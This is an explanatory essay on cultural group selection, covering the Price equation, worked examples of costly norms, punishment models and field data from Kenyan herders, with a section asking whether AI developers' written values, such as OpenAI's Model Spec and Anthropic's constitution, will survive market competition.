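# Cultural group selection and whether the values of the AI era will be chosen or selected

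## What it means for a value to be chosen or selected

Cultural group selection is a theory of how standards of behaviour spread among people. Some customs help a group grow, hold together or win wars. According to the theory, these customs become common because groups that have them do better than groups that lack them, whether or not anyone intended the result. Charles Darwin proposed an early version in *The Descent of Man*, arguing that a tribe whose members were ready to help one another and to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. In *Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2024) traces the mathematics behind the modern version to two books from the 1980s, one by Luigi Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman and the other by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson.

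If the theory is right, it casts doubt on whether any value that people adopt on purpose will last. A community may choose to be gentle but have neighbours who are not gentle and who grow faster. The same doubt applies to artificial intelligence (AI), since companies now set out in writing what values their systems should have while competing hard with one another.

### Culture, norms and groups

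Researchers in this field use *culture* broadly. The Cultural Evolution Society, in *What is cultural evolution?*, defines it as any information that passes between individuals through social learning rather than genes. Recipes and grammar count, and Vallinder, in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, includes values and preferences. Culture in this sense is a second inheritance system. People get their genes from two parents, but they pick up culture from teachers, strangers and books as well. People also often change a practice to achieve something, whereas genetic mutation has no aim.

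Selection can act on culture when people vary in what they do, others learn it from them, and some variants do better than others. In Vallinder's example, hunters in one community use arrows of different lengths. Some lengths bring down more game, and the hunters who use them survive more often and attract more imitators. Any such regular difference in survival, growth or imitation is a *selective pressure*. Culture can also change by chance alone, as when a small population loses a custom, and through what Vallinder calls guided variation, in which people redesign customs before passing them on. People can therefore deliberately design the variants even where competition determines which ones last.

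A *norm* is a standard of behaviour that members of a group share and enforce through disapproval or punishment. People's behaviour can depart from their norms. Smith (2020), in *Cultural group selection and human cooperation*, cites the Mukogodo of Kenya, whose stated norm is to prefer sons but who in practice invest more in their daughters. An *institution* is a set of linked norms or formal rules that organises how people deal with one another. It may be as informal as a taboo or as formal as a police force.

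The *groups* include tribes, churches, firms and nations, and most people belong to several at once. What helps one group can hurt the larger group around it. For instance, favouring relatives strengthens a clan but may weaken the tribe it belongs to.

Groups can compete on the strength of their norms only if those norms stay different even though people move between groups and talk to each other. *Conformist learning*, which means copying the most common behaviour disproportionately often, helps keep them different. Vallinder gives the example of a shopper who finds that three of five review sites recommend the same headphones. If shoppers in that position buy those headphones more than 60 per cent of the time, they are conforming. Punishment has a similar effect, because newcomers who are punished for every breach soon adopt the local rule. Groups can therefore settle on different norms,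 each of which sustains itself, and competition between such groups is called *equilibrium selection*. Researchers measure how far groups differ by the *between-group share of variation*, or F, which is 0 when all the variation in a trait lies within groups and 1 when all of it lies between them.

### Three routes by which a norm spreads

*Cultural group selection plays an essential role in explaining human cooperation* (Richerson, Baldini and colleagues, 2016) describes three ways a norm that benefits its group can spread once groups differ.

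Groups with the norm may replace groups without it by growing faster, founding daughter groups, getting through shortages or winning wars. This is relatively slow, but it works even if nobody notices the norm. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* gives an everyday example from the gangs that lobster fishers form. Outsiders cannot see a gang's good bookkeeping system, so they may never copy it, but such systems will still spread if gangs that fail to develop one tend to fold while the others expand.

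Imitation is quicker. A neighbouring gang can see from the antennas on a gang's boats that its members use radios, and can fit radios of its own. Researchers call copying people who are visibly doing better *payoff-biased imitation*. It favours group-beneficial norms only when people copy members of other groups. Within a group, as Smith points out, the person who is visibly doing better is often the one who takes from the common pot without contributing, and copying that person spreads selfishness.

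People can also move. An office worker leaves a firm where managers shout, joins one where they don't, and learns the manners of the new place. The first firm shrinks, and its owners may eventually copy the competitor to stop losing staff.

### Where decisions come in

Human choices drive two of these three routes, as Richerson and colleagues remark. The gang decides to fit radios and the office worker decides to leave. Smith notes that whether this is selection depends on what one counts. There is no selection if one counts children, only people trying to better themselves, but there is if one counts how many people hold each norm, because the norms of successful groups have gained holders at the expense of others. Both descriptions fit the same events, so "chosen" and "selected" cannot be opposites.

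Researchers disagree about how much thought goes into these decisions. According to *The Cultural Evolution of Human Nature*, a review of one of Boyd's later books, Boyd emphasizes blind imitation and gives little weight to conscious problem-solving. Smith, by contrast, argues that people evaluate their norms and try to redesign the bad ones. One of Smith's examples is the Turkish fishing village of Alanya, where fishers were exhausting their stocks in the 1970s. After about ten years of trial and error, they settled on new rules for fishing rights that let them catch and punish cheats quickly. They had not copied the rules from a more successful village, and no contest with another village forced the change. Smith concedes that historical evidence of this sort is fragmentary, and a few villages cannot show how most norms arose. But Alanya shows that a group can choose a norm without selection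 between groups.

Many separate decisions, however careful, do not amount to a decision about the whole. Suppose every shop in a town closes on Sundays and every shopkeeper likes it that way. Then one shopkeeper starts opening on Sundays and takes trade from the rest. The others decide to follow one at a time, each after thinking it over. A year later every shop opens on Sundays, an outcome none of the shopkeepers chose. Their weekly takings are about what they were, and they have all lost their day off.

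### A counterfactual test

One way to tell a chosen value from a selected one is to ask whether the outcome would have been different if the previously dominant actors could have decided together. The shopkeepers would have kept Sundays free, so competition produced the Sunday trade.

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies the same comparison to the whole world. Assadi defines an *evolutionary future* as one in which competition between actors takes the world in "a direction that almost no one would have chosen". That world must differ greatly and lastingly from the one the earlier dominant actors would have chosen. Assadi's main example from the past is the rise of agriculture.

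A compromise that leaves everyone somewhat dissatisfied still counts as chosen rather than selected, as long as it lies within the range of bargains the dominant actors might have struck at the start. Competition that somebody set up for a purpose doesn't count as selection either, so a world where firms compete for customers and politicians for votes may be a chosen one. This second exclusion covers much of modern economic life. Richerson and colleagues describe how states break up monopolies and outlaw collusion to make firms compete. They add that these states may themselves be under selection, as some countries prosper and others copy them. A designed contest may therefore sit inside a larger one that nobody designed, so one has to apply the test at each level separately.

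The test has other difficulties. It relies on the wishes of whoever held power at the start, so it could classify the end of an oppressive custom as "unchosen" merely because the oppressors would have voted to keep it. The result also depends on when people are asked. Competition can change what people want, as Assadi stresses, and the shopkeepers' grandchildren may be fond of Sunday shopping. Judged by the grandchildren's wishes, the outcome looks chosen, so the comparison has to start from the actors who were there before the competition began. The test also assumes that those actors would have known what they were choosing. Assadi grants that choosing a future takes a great deal of knowledge about distant consequences, and leaves open whether anyone could have it.

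A second comparison is necessary because people may want a value that would have won anyway. Every lobster gang might vote for good bookkeeping, but it would have spread without the vote. Vallinder calls an outcome *contingent* only if competitive pressure would not have brought it about sooner or later, so the spread of bookkeeping would not be contingent. A *chosen value* is one that prevails because actors able to decide wanted it, and that would not have prevailed otherwise. A *selected value* is one that prevails because its holders outcompeted others or attracted more imitators, regardless of what anyone wanted overall. A selected value may still be welcome. The informative cases are values that put their holders at a disadvantage, because only then do people's wishes and competitive pressure favor different outcomes.

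### What spreads, what people want and what is good

Whether a norm has spread, whether people wanted it, and whether it is good are separate questions, and the answer to one does not settle the others. It is easy to assume, though, that people wanted a norm because it spread, and that it is good because they wanted it.

In cultural selection, a norm succeeds when many people come to hold it, even if they have fewer descendants as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* recounts how Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman explained the spread of small families in Italy. Women learned the practice from friends and from other women of their mothers' generation. If daughters had learned only from their own mothers, the habit of having many children would have persisted, because the women who had it left more daughters.

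Success of this kind is not evidence that a value is good. Smith quotes an argument by Boyd and Richerson that if everybody agrees to punish anyone who fails to do X, then doing X benefits the individual, whether X helps the group or ruins it. Competition between groups may weed out the ruinous norms, but it favours whatever gives a group an advantage, and a norm of courage in raiding helps the raiders and harms their neighbours. The Cultural Evolution Society likewise rejects the idea that one society ranks above another because it is "more evolved".

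Assadi defines an evolutionary future without judging it good or bad, and allows that such a future might be worth choosing. Assadi uses a separate term, *value erosion*, for a large and lasting loss of what is valuable through competitive pressure. Assadi leaves open whether an evolutionary future would cause value erosion.

A chosen future can also be a bad one. Vallinder argues for leaving values open to competition. Much of what people know how to do came from generations of trial and error rather than design, and nearly every past era held some values that now look defective or horrifying. People living later will probably think the same of the present. Vallinder therefore warns against early *lock-in*, in which some values or institutions become fixed for a very long time. A ruler who imposed one set of values on the whole world would end the competition, and the result could be dreadful.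 This is a strong argument against haste but a weaker one for competition itself, because trial and error improves things only if the better variants tend to win. Vallinder recognizes this and discusses proposals for helping better values win, including free speech, relatively free migration and rules to stop any one country from dominating the rest.

### Values that developers write down

Developers of AI systems now publish the values they intend those systems to have. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, does this in its Model Spec, which covers matters such as when a model should follow an instruction or refuse it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the document as a target and acknowledges that the company's models do not yet fully meet it. Training can lag behind the text or instill something contrary to it, and no training covers every situation. A model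 may also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in a new situation. This gap between stated values and behavior resembles the one between what Mukogodo parents say about sons and what they do.

Anthropic, a competitor, published a "constitution" for its Claude models in January 2026. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Mor, Abend and colleagues describe its aim as instilling in Claude the values Anthropic wants it to follow. Both companies are trying to set *AI character*, the stable dispositions of an AI system, such as its honesty, obedience and readiness to refuse.

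All three routes are open to AI character in principle. If a company fails, its models' character may disappear from the market. Customers can switch to another company's system. Imitation is easier than it is for most human institutions, since anyone may reuse the text of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) without permission, although copying the text is not enough to copy the character. Even within one company, the written values may not apply to every product. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models and says some of its specialised models do not fully fit it.

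Some of the pressure is already documented. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* quotes OpenAI's remark, in an earlier update, that developers who restrict their users too tightly "will be less competitive in an open market". OpenAI offered this as a reason to trust the market to correct needless restrictions. But competition would also push developers to drop a justified restriction if users disliked it just as much. The companies have chosen these values in the everyday sense that someone decided on them, but the values will be chosen in the stricter sense only if they hold when a refusal loses a company customers or slows an army down, and a rival supplies a system that does not refuse.

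## What mathematical models say about when group competition fixes a norm

A norm can help a group while requiring each person who follows it to give something up. People who ignore such a norm do better than followers in the same group, so the norm tends to become less common within each group. It can still become more common overall if groups with many followers grow fast enough to make up for those losses. Researchers use models of cultural group selection to calculate how fast that growth must be and to study what could sustain it.

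### The Price equation for groups

Most of these models build on an equation that George Price published in the early 1970s. Henrich (2003) derives the version for groups in *Cultural group selection, coevolutionary processes and large-scale cooperation*, using only school algebra.

In a population divided into groups, let q be a group's share of the population, x the share of its members who follow the norm, and w its fitness, meaning the number of members it will have in the next round for each member it has now. A bar marks an average over the whole population, so w̄ is mean fitness and x̄ is the overall frequency of the norm. The symbol Δ means a change from one round to the next, and Σ means a sum over all groups.

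Groups with above-average fitness make up more of the population in the next round, so a group's new share is qw/w̄. Meanwhile the frequency of the norm inside the group moves from x to x + Δx. Adding the groups together gives the new overall frequency:

x̄ + Δx̄ = Σ (qw/w̄)(x + Δx)

The old frequency, x̄, is Σ qx. Subtracting it from both sides and multiplying by w̄ gives:

w̄Δx̄ = Σ q(w − w̄)x + Σ qwΔx

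The sum containing w − w̄ is a covariance, which is positive when groups with more followers are fitter. The sum containing Δx is an average over groups, written E. The equation therefore becomes:

**w̄Δx̄ = Cov(w, x) + E(wΔx)**

The change in the norm's frequency, multiplied by mean fitness, is the sum of two terms. The first is the covariance between a group's fitness and the norm's frequency in that group, which measures the effect of competition between groups. The second is the average change in the norm's frequency within groups, weighted by each group's fitness.

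The equation is a piece of accounting that holds for any population. Henrich remarks that x could be the frequency of hydrogen atoms in a cluster of galaxies. The equation gives the quantities that determine whether group competition matters, but cannot show that group competition does matter. To apply the equation to culture, Henrich replaces the number of offspring with *cultural fitness*, which is roughly how much a person's way of behaving influences what people do in the next period. A group's new "members" may be children, recruits or people elsewhere who have copied the group.

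### Two villages and an irrigation channel

In a hypothetical example, two villages of equal size have a norm of helping to repair the irrigation channel. Each villager has a baseline fitness of 1 and gains 0.5 times the share of their village that follows the norm, whether or not they help. Each follower also loses 0.1 in fitness from the effort of helping.

| | Village A | Village B |
|---|---|---|
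| Followers at the start | 80% | 20% |
| Fitness of a non-follower | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| Fitness of a follower | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Average fitness of the village | 1.32 | 1.08 |
| Followers after one round | 78.8% | 18.5% |

The share of people who follow the norm falls in both villages. But village A, where most of the followers live, grows more, so the share across the two villages rises from 50 per cent to 51.7 per cent. In the Price equation, the covariance is 0.036 and the average within-village change is −0.016. Their sum, 0.020, divided by the mean fitness of 1.2, gives the rise of 1.7 percentage points.

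If people now marry and move between the villages until 60 per cent of one and 40 per cent of the other follow the norm, the overall frequency is still 50 per cent, and repairing the channel has the same burdens and benefits as before. But the covariance shrinks to 0.004, because the villages now differ less in both their share of followers and their fitness. The within-village loss grows to −0.024, because more followers live beside people who take advantage of them. After one round the norm has fallen to 48.3 per cent, even if no villager has changed their mind about the channel.

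Even when the villages don't mix, the norm's rise is temporary. Starting from 80 and 20 per cent, the norm peaks at about 59 per cent after eight rounds and then declines towards zero, because by then village A makes up most of the population and non-followers are still gaining within it. Group competition can preserve a costly norm only if something keeps renewing the differences between groups.

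### How different the groups have to be

Call the benefit b and the cost c, so that b is 0.5 and c is 0.1. A village's average fitness rises by b − c for each unit increase in its share of followers, so the covariance equals b − c times the variance between villages. The loss inside the villages equals c times the average variance within them. The norm spreads when

(b − c) × variance between > c × variance within

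Adding c times the variance between to both sides turns this into b × variance between > c × total variance. Since F, the between-group share of variation, is the variance between groups divided by the total, the condition is simply:

**F > c/b**

Here c/b is 0.2. With the villages at 80 and 20 per cent, F is 0.36 and the norm spreads. At 60 and 40 per cent, F is 0.04 and it declines.

Richerson and colleagues write the same condition as group benefit divided by individual cost > (1 − F)/F, where the group benefit is net of the cost. The required ratio rises steeply as groups become more alike. When F is 0.5, the net benefit only has to exceed the cost. When F is 0.1, it has to be more than nine times the cost, and when F is 0.01, more than 99 times. Many beliefs in their survey data have an F above 0.01.

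Migration lowers F quickly. Henrich imagines one group of only altruists and another of only egoists, so that F starts at 1, and then has them exchange 5 per cent of their members every generation. Without selection, F falls below 0.2 by the eighth generation and is close to zero by the fortieth. This is the main reason most biologists doubt that genetic selection between groups has made animals altruistic. Migrants' children inherit their parents' genes wherever they grow up.

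Group size matters too. If groups form at random, F averages 1 divided by the number of people in a group. In a group of four, F is 0.25, and the channel norm spreads without help because each follower gets back a quarter of the benefit they create. In a group of a thousand, F is only 0.001. Cooperation is therefore hard to explain mainly in large groups of unrelated people.

The condition also assumes that every group competes equally with every other. Real groups mostly compete with their neighbours, which tend to be similar, so a cooperative group often gains at the expense of other cooperative groups. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* describes this as a cancellation effect that makes costly cooperation harder to evolve, though still possible.

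### What keeps cultural groups different

Culture is a better candidate than genes for group selection because migrants can change their customs. One reason they do is conformist learning. Suppose that after the villages have mixed to 60 and 40 per cent, each learner looks at three people and does what most of them do. One round of this moves the villages to about 65 and 35 per cent. Three rounds, with no further migration and ignoring payoffs, bring them back to 80 and 20, and F rises from 0.04 to about 0.37.

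Because conformism pushes down whatever is rare, it also drives out a helpful norm that has only a few followers in each group. *Why humans might help strangers* cites models in which conformist learning undermines helping for this sort of reason, and concludes that costly helping evolves more easily through genes than through culture. *Rapid cultural adaptation can facilitate the evolution of large-scale cooperation* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) replies that one such model, by Laurent Lehmann and Marcus Feldman, mixes all the groups completely in every generation. No kind of learning could keep groups different under that assumption. Conformism is therefore best seen as a force that preserves differences between groups after something else has created them.

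Coordination has a similar effect, even when nobody imitates the majority for its own sake. When a practice works only if others share it, newcomers have a practical reason to switch. Henrich gives the example of two early human groups, one communicating by gesture and the other by voice. A speaker who joins the gesturers can't communicate with them. Selection inside each group therefore favours the local system, and in this case even genetic differences between the groups could survive substantial migration.

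Many norms are hard to observe directly, so learners use markers such as dialect and dress to judge who knows the local rules and whom to copy. Richerson and colleagues point out that this makes migrants less likely to be copied. They add that complicated institutions are hard to copy because even insiders may understand only their own part.

### Punishment can hold almost any norm in place

Punishment is the most far-reaching mechanism. The argument that it can sustain any norm, useful or ruinous, rests on Boyd and Richerson's 1992 model. The result holds if punishment harms the person punished enough and the punisher little enough.

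Suppose a village requires everyone to wear a heavy ceremonial hat on market days. The hat benefits nobody and causes its wearer 1 unit of discomfort. A bare-headed villager loses 3 units if everybody joins in punishing, and proportionately less if only some do. Wearing the hat is therefore the better choice when more than a third of the village punishes. Two states can sustain themselves, one in which nearly everyone punishes and all wear hats, and one in which almost no one punishes and all go bare-headed. A villager who dislikes the hat, or has thought of a better one, can do little alone to change the norm.

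It is hard to explain why anyone bothers to punish. Confronting people takes time and makes enemies, and a villager who wears the hat but leaves the confrontations to others enjoys the same orderly market without either burden. Henrich and Boyd (2001) note that punishers provide a public good, which people who cooperate but never punish can exploit. Theorists call this the *second-order free-rider problem*. Boyd and Richerson's solution was to have people also punish those who fail to punish. Henrich objects that this is something of a mathematical trick, since it spreads the burden over an endless chain of people punishing non-punishers, which nobody could keep track of.

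Punishment is easier to explain if people also tend to conform. In a village where almost everyone wears the hat, there is hardly anyone to punish, so punishers are only slightly worse off than people who don't punish. Even a mild tendency to copy the common practice can then keep people willing to punish.

*Group Cooperation without Group Selection* questions the whole result. Boyd and Richerson's simpler model, in which people punished only free riders, already sustained substantial cooperation. The conclusion that "anything and everything" can be stable came from the version in which people also punish non-punishers, which real people may not do. If this criticism is right, norms like the hat are rarer than the 1992 result suggests, and competition between groups has fewer alternatives to select among, though the alternatives that come from coordination would remain.

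### Competition between norms that are already stable

Equilibrium selection is competition between groups with different self-sustaining norms. Unlike in the case of the irrigation channel, the members of each group have good reason to follow their own norm, so it does not erode from inside. Migration has little effect as long as newcomers adapt faster than they arrive. Competition then only has to select among norms that are already stable. In Henrich's example, some groups communicate by speech and others by gesture. Speech works in the dark, through dense forest and when people's hands are full. A group of speakers may therefore outgrow a group of gesturers, even though a single speaker could never convert them.

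Richerson, Boyd and Henrich (2002), in *Cultural Evolution of Human Cooperation*, remark that nearly all evolutionary biologists would accept group selection where an interaction has several stable outcomes. They also point out that a losing group only has to break up socially. Its members can survive, join the winners and adopt their customs. This mixing would ruin selection on genes but hardly affects selection on norms.

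Payoff-biased imitation can work while groups remain intact. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (Boyd and Richerson, 2002) models how it works when some of the people copied belong to neighbouring groups. The model has two norms, and each is the better choice for an individual when most people nearby follow it. One of them also benefits the whole group.

The later paper by Boyd and colleagues uses payoffs of the same kind. Suppose a person who doesn't follow the beneficial norm earns 1 + gx, where x is again the local share of followers and g is the size of the group benefit. A follower earns 1 + gx + s(x − t), where t is the tipping point above which following pays and s is the strength of the local incentive. If, for example, g is 0.5, s is 0.1 and t is 0.5, each person earns 1.55 in a group where everybody follows the norm and 1 in a neighboring group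 where nobody does.

Some people in the poorer group notice their neighbours' success and copy them. They are worse off at first, at 0.95, because most people around them still follow the old norm, and comparing themselves with fellow villagers inclines them to go back to it. But the richer neighbours keep attracting imitators, while hardly anyone in the rich group is tempted to copy the poor one. If contact is frequent enough to bring the share of followers above one half, followers do better within their own group too, and the rest of the group soon adopts the norm. That group can then serve as an example to the next. The same process can combine useful norms that arose in different groups.

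Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, asks whether this is group selection, since a norm that spreads inside a new group must surely benefit individuals there. But the norm benefits them only past the tipping point. Below it, people imitate their neighbours only because the neighbours are succeeding as a group.

Fast copying also keeps F, the between-group share of variation, high. Boyd and colleagues simulated 500 groups of 100 people, half of them starting with one norm and half with the other. In each round, people had a 2 per cent chance of looking outside their own group for someone to copy. F fell to about 0.2 when differences in payoff influenced copying only weakly, but settled near 0.8 when the influence was strong. The simulation gave neither norm a group benefit, so it shows only that groups can stay different.

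Models by Lehmann and colleagues, in which culture can make altruism harder to evolve, assume that learning is weak compared with the flow of people and ideas between groups. Boyd and colleagues treat the relative strength of learning as an empirical question. They favour strong learning because new practices often take over a population in less than a generation. That is good evidence that people can learn quickly, but it doesn't establish that they learn cooperative norms quickly.

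### Three versions of the theory

These models do not all predict the same behaviour. Smith sorts them into three versions, and some disputes over cultural group selection arise because people treat a criticism of one version as a criticism of all three.

*Maladaptive* cultural group selection relies on people copying the majority, or prestigious individuals, even against their own interests, so that they learn to cooperate with little regard for whether they benefit. Smith illustrates this with an example from a book by Richerson and Boyd, in which the members of a religious group help one another and the people of a neighbouring group without religion help no one. Anyone in the religious group would be better off giving up both the faith and the helping, and a few do, but conformism keeps most people helping, and the religious group outcompetes its neighbour. Smith thinks this is an unlikely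 explanation of human cooperation, because players in economic games who could learn from one another tended to copy high earners rather than the majority.

In the *normative* version, people obey because others would punish them if they did not. Following the norm is then in their own interest, and they keep doing so even if groups stop competing. If this version is right, we would expect people to punish breaches simply because they are breaches, some groups to be stuck with useless or harmful rules, and the rules that have survived competition to mostly help the group. Smith finds this version more plausible for large-scale cooperation but thinks the evidence for indiscriminate punishment is weak, since people seem to punish mainly when they stand to gain from it later. People may also obey because they like to. *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*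 models people who weigh material payoffs against the satisfaction of complying, with a weight that differs from person to person. Someone who gives that satisfaction enough weight may be no worse off overall for following a norm.

The *mechanism-neutral* version leaves open why members comply. Burdensome institutions persist because groups that have them beat groups that lack them, above all in war. The irrigation example fits this version, since the norm declines inside both villages and persists only because village A grows faster. On this version, institutions should become simpler and less burdensome when competition stops. A long peace would therefore help to tell the versions apart, because only a norm that rests on punishment would outlast it.

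People can also design rules that make cooperation worthwhile without any competition between groups, as the fishers of Alanya showed. Smith notes that in many communities that share a fishery or a water supply, those who catch cheats keep the fines, which solves the second-order free-rider problem. In the villages, a reliable fine of more than 0.1 for skipping repairs would make following the norm the better choice for everyone, and the norm would spread in both villages at any level of F.

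### Whether this is kin selection in other terms

The biologist Stuart West and colleagues object that group selection adds nothing to *kin selection*, the theory that organisms help others in proportion to how likely those others are to share the helping trait. Under its central formula, Hamilton's rule, helping evolves when rb > c, where r is relatedness. The condition F > c/b is the same inequality with F in place of r. In the villages at 80 and 20 per cent, F is 0.36 and b is 0.5, so Fb is 0.18, which exceeds the cost of 0.1. West and colleagues also argue that cooperation among people who are not relatives usually benefits the cooperators themselves, so there is no altruism to explain.

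Henrich concedes the point about the mathematics and extends it. Even tit-for-tat, in which two people meet repeatedly and each copies the other's last move, can be described as group selection if each pair counts as a group. In Henrich's version, selection between pairs favors cooperation by 0.167 per round and selection within pairs works against it by 0.33 in total, so cooperation spreads once pairs play more than two rounds. A conventional analysis would give the same answer, because these methods are different ways of describing the same process. Both leave open why cooperators tend to interact with other cooperators.

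Among animals, r is above zero mostly because relatives inherit the same genes from a recent ancestor, and it falls as a group gets larger. In the cultural simulation by Boyd and colleagues, r was 0.8 in groups of 100 because people copied whatever succeeded locally, and common descent contributed little. One may call this relatedness, but nobody could predict its value from a family tree. Smith also notes that kin-selection analysis becomes difficult when the payoff to helping depends on what others do, as it does wherever there is a tipping point.

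The claim about mutual benefit counts against the maladaptive version but not the normative one. Smith quotes Boyd as saying that the theory concerns competition between stable social arrangements, not "the evolution of individually costly group-beneficial behavior". Both sides can agree that if punishment already makes a norm worth following, the people who follow it are not altruists. They still have to explain why one society has this norm and its neighbour has another, and which norm will spread, and they cannot do that by applying Hamilton's rule within either society.

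### When intentions make a difference

In these models, what people want for the world as a whole has little influence on the outcome when:

- A norm costs its followers nothing inside the group and makes the group fitter. It then spreads at any F above zero, even if no one has noticed what it does.
- A norm is costly, F stays above c/b round after round, and nobody is able to change the costs, the benefits or the amount of mixing.
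- Groups have settled on different stable norms and people copy better-off neighbours. Each copier wants a better life, and the neighbours' norm spreads whether or not anyone hoped it would become universal.
- A norm gives each group an edge over the others but leaves everyone poorer once all have adopted it. The covariance depends on relative fitness, so a loss that falls equally on every group does nothing to slow the norm down.

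Intentions can change the outcome when:

- Members can alter what it costs to follow or break a norm, for instance by agreeing on a fine. This can reverse the direction of change inside the group.
- A norm would be stable if it were common, but no group has adopted it yet. Chance may carry a small group past the tipping point, whereas a large one usually needs people who agree to change together.
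- People can decide whom to admit, whom to copy or what to let outsiders see, and so raise or lower F.
- Groups do not differ in a norm, or the norm has no bearing on their success. The covariance is then zero, and competition favours no particular outcome.
- Groups can agree to limit their competition and can enforce the agreement. The models take the strength of competition as given, so they offer no estimate of how often groups manage this.

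## What field data from small-scale societies show

The models apply to real societies only if neighbouring groups keep different norms for long periods and those norms affect which groups succeed. Richerson and colleagues turn these requirements into five questions. Do people inherit culture in a way that lets it evolve? Do they inherit the norms behind their institutions? Do large groups differ enough? Do groups compete, and does culture influence who wins? Do people have adaptations for cooperation that most plausibly arose through such competition? If the answer to any of these were no, researchers would turn to other hypotheses. Richerson and colleagues answer yes to all five, though they concede that nobody has accurately measured the strength of any of the three routes by which norms spread.

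### Whether groups keep their customs

Researchers can test whether customs are inherited by comparing them with the family tree of languages. If peoples with related languages share customs even in different surroundings, they probably inherited both the languages and the customs from the same ancestors. Richerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 47 customs in 277 African societies. Family and kinship customs followed language closely, while local vegetation had its strongest effect on economic customs. Among speakers of the Tupi languages of South America, customs in several areas of life usually changed fewer than five times in ten thousand years.

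When customs last this long, even slow competition between groups has time to act on them. But cooperation may be less durable than kinship. Smith's review notes that food-sharing shows little sign of being inherited along language lines, and that cooperation among foragers can change within a generation. Even when a custom does follow language lines, this shows only that people inherited it, and useless customs can be inherited as faithfully as useful ones.

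### How much neighbouring groups differ

The best-known measurement is in *Culture rather than genes provides greater scope for the evolution of large-scale human prosociality* (2009), by Adrian Bell, Peter Richerson and Richard McElreath. They used the World Values Survey, an international poll of attitudes and beliefs, to calculate F, the between-group share of variation, for neighbouring countries, and compared it with F for genes. Cultural F was about ten times as high among neighbours that might compete. Cognition and Culture's *The cultural group selection hypothesis* quotes their remark that the cultural figures are probably underestimates.

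Countries are not small-scale societies, however, and older ethnographies are little help. Most ethnographers wrote down a people's rule but not how many people agreed with it, so nobody can calculate F from their reports.

Handley and Mathew (2020), in *Human large-scale cooperation as a product of competition between cultural groups*, collected the missing kind of data from the Turkana, Samburu, Rendille and Borana, four herding peoples of northern Kenya. They asked 759 people from nine clans whether they agreed with 49 statements about proper behaviour in matters such as raiding, punishment and family life. They then calculated F for each norm and averaged the results.

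The table applies the models' condition to Handley and Mathew's figures. The condition is that net group benefit divided by individual cost > (1 − F)/F. The genetic figure, which they quote for comparison, is the highest found among 27 adjacent ethnic groups in one province of the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

| Groups compared | F | Net group benefit needed per unit of individual cost |
|---|---|---|
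| Neighbouring Congolese peoples, genes | 0.002 at most | at least 499 |
| Clans and territorial sections within a Kenyan people, norms | 0.002 to 0.058 | 499 down to 16 |
| Different Kenyan peoples, norms | 0.087 to 0.215 | 10.5 down to 3.7 |

A norm that requires individual sacrifice could spread through competition between peoples if its net benefit to the group were roughly four to ten times the sacrifice. Between the most similar clans, the benefit would have to be much larger, on the same scale as for genes. If competition favours cooperation that requires sacrifice here, it should favour cooperation with one's whole people more than with one's clan alone.

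These are averages, but the condition depends on the F of the particular costly norm. Discover's *Unitary mindfulness in collective action* points out that language alone can often distinguish two neighbouring peoples perfectly, which would put its F at 1. But speaking the local language is no sacrifice, so its high F does not help explain sacrifice. Neighbouring ethnic groups also do not always differ much in their norms. Between ethnic groups in the same country, F for answers to the World Values Survey is only about 0.01 to 0.02, so the benefit would have to be 49 to 99 times the cost to meet the condition.

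The threshold matters less where punishment makes a norm worth following. This may be the case among the Turkana, whose men beat and fine members of their own age group for cowardice on cattle raids.

*Why cultural distance can promote – or impede – group-beneficial outcomes* (2024) makes a more basic criticism, that an F of 0.01, 0.1 or 0.6 is neither large nor small until somebody specifies how the trait affects people. Researchers mostly justify using F by pointing to models in which each cooperator gives up a fixed amount and produces a fixed benefit, but many real tasks don't work that way. Suppose two villages each have a flood bank that fails unless 60 per cent of the villagers help maintain it. If 70 per cent help in both villages, F is zero and both stay dry. If 90 per cent help in one and 50 per cent in the other, the average is still 70 per cent and F is 0.19, but the second village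 floods. If the average is only 50 per cent, two identical villages both flood, whereas a split of 80 and 20 per cent saves one of them. Researchers therefore can't conclude from a measured F that group competition is strong unless they also know how the norm affects people at different levels of support.

### How fast groups replace one another

Even if groups differ enough, competition between them may be too slow to matter. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection?*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used ethnographers' records of small groups in New Guinea, which fought, broke up and absorbed one another's members, to estimate how often groups went extinct. They counted a group as extinct even if its members survived and joined other groups. From these rates, they estimated that a norm that benefits its group would take 500 to 1,000 years to spread to most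 groups in a region.

A simplified calculation shows why group selection takes so long to spread a norm. Suppose one group in ten has a helpful norm, and groups with the norm never fail. In each generation, 10 per cent of the other groups fail, and the surviving groups fill the vacant places in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of groups with the norm to groups without it then grows by a factor of 1/0.9 per generation. For the norm to spread from one group in ten to nine in ten, the ratio has to rise 81-fold, from 1/9 to 9. That takes about 42 generations, or a little over 1,000 years if a generation is 25 years. If 20 per cent of the other groups fail in each generation, it takes about 500 years.

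The norm spreads even more slowly if groups that have it sometimes fail through bad luck. If 5 per cent of them fail in each generation, against 10 per cent of the others, the same spread takes about 2,000 years. The speed depends on the difference in failure rates that the norm itself causes, so there can be little selection on a particular custom even in a region where wars are common and many clans disappear.

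Richerson and colleagues consider the estimate from New Guinea consistent with the gradual growth of societies in size and complexity over the last ten thousand years. That is reasonable for changes on that scale, but replacement cannot explain a norm that appears and spreads within a lifetime. Replacement also requires the norm to stay useful, and the groups to stay different, for twenty to forty generations. The fishers of Alanya worked out new rules in about ten years, and at that rate a village could run fifty such trials in 500 years.

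Slow replacement therefore leaves people plenty of time to change a norm on purpose, though imitation and migration work faster and leave less. But Smith doubts that even imitation and migration explain how quickly some communities adjust their cooperation to local conditions, and thinks individual judgement is a more likely cause.

### Whom Kenyan herders think they should help

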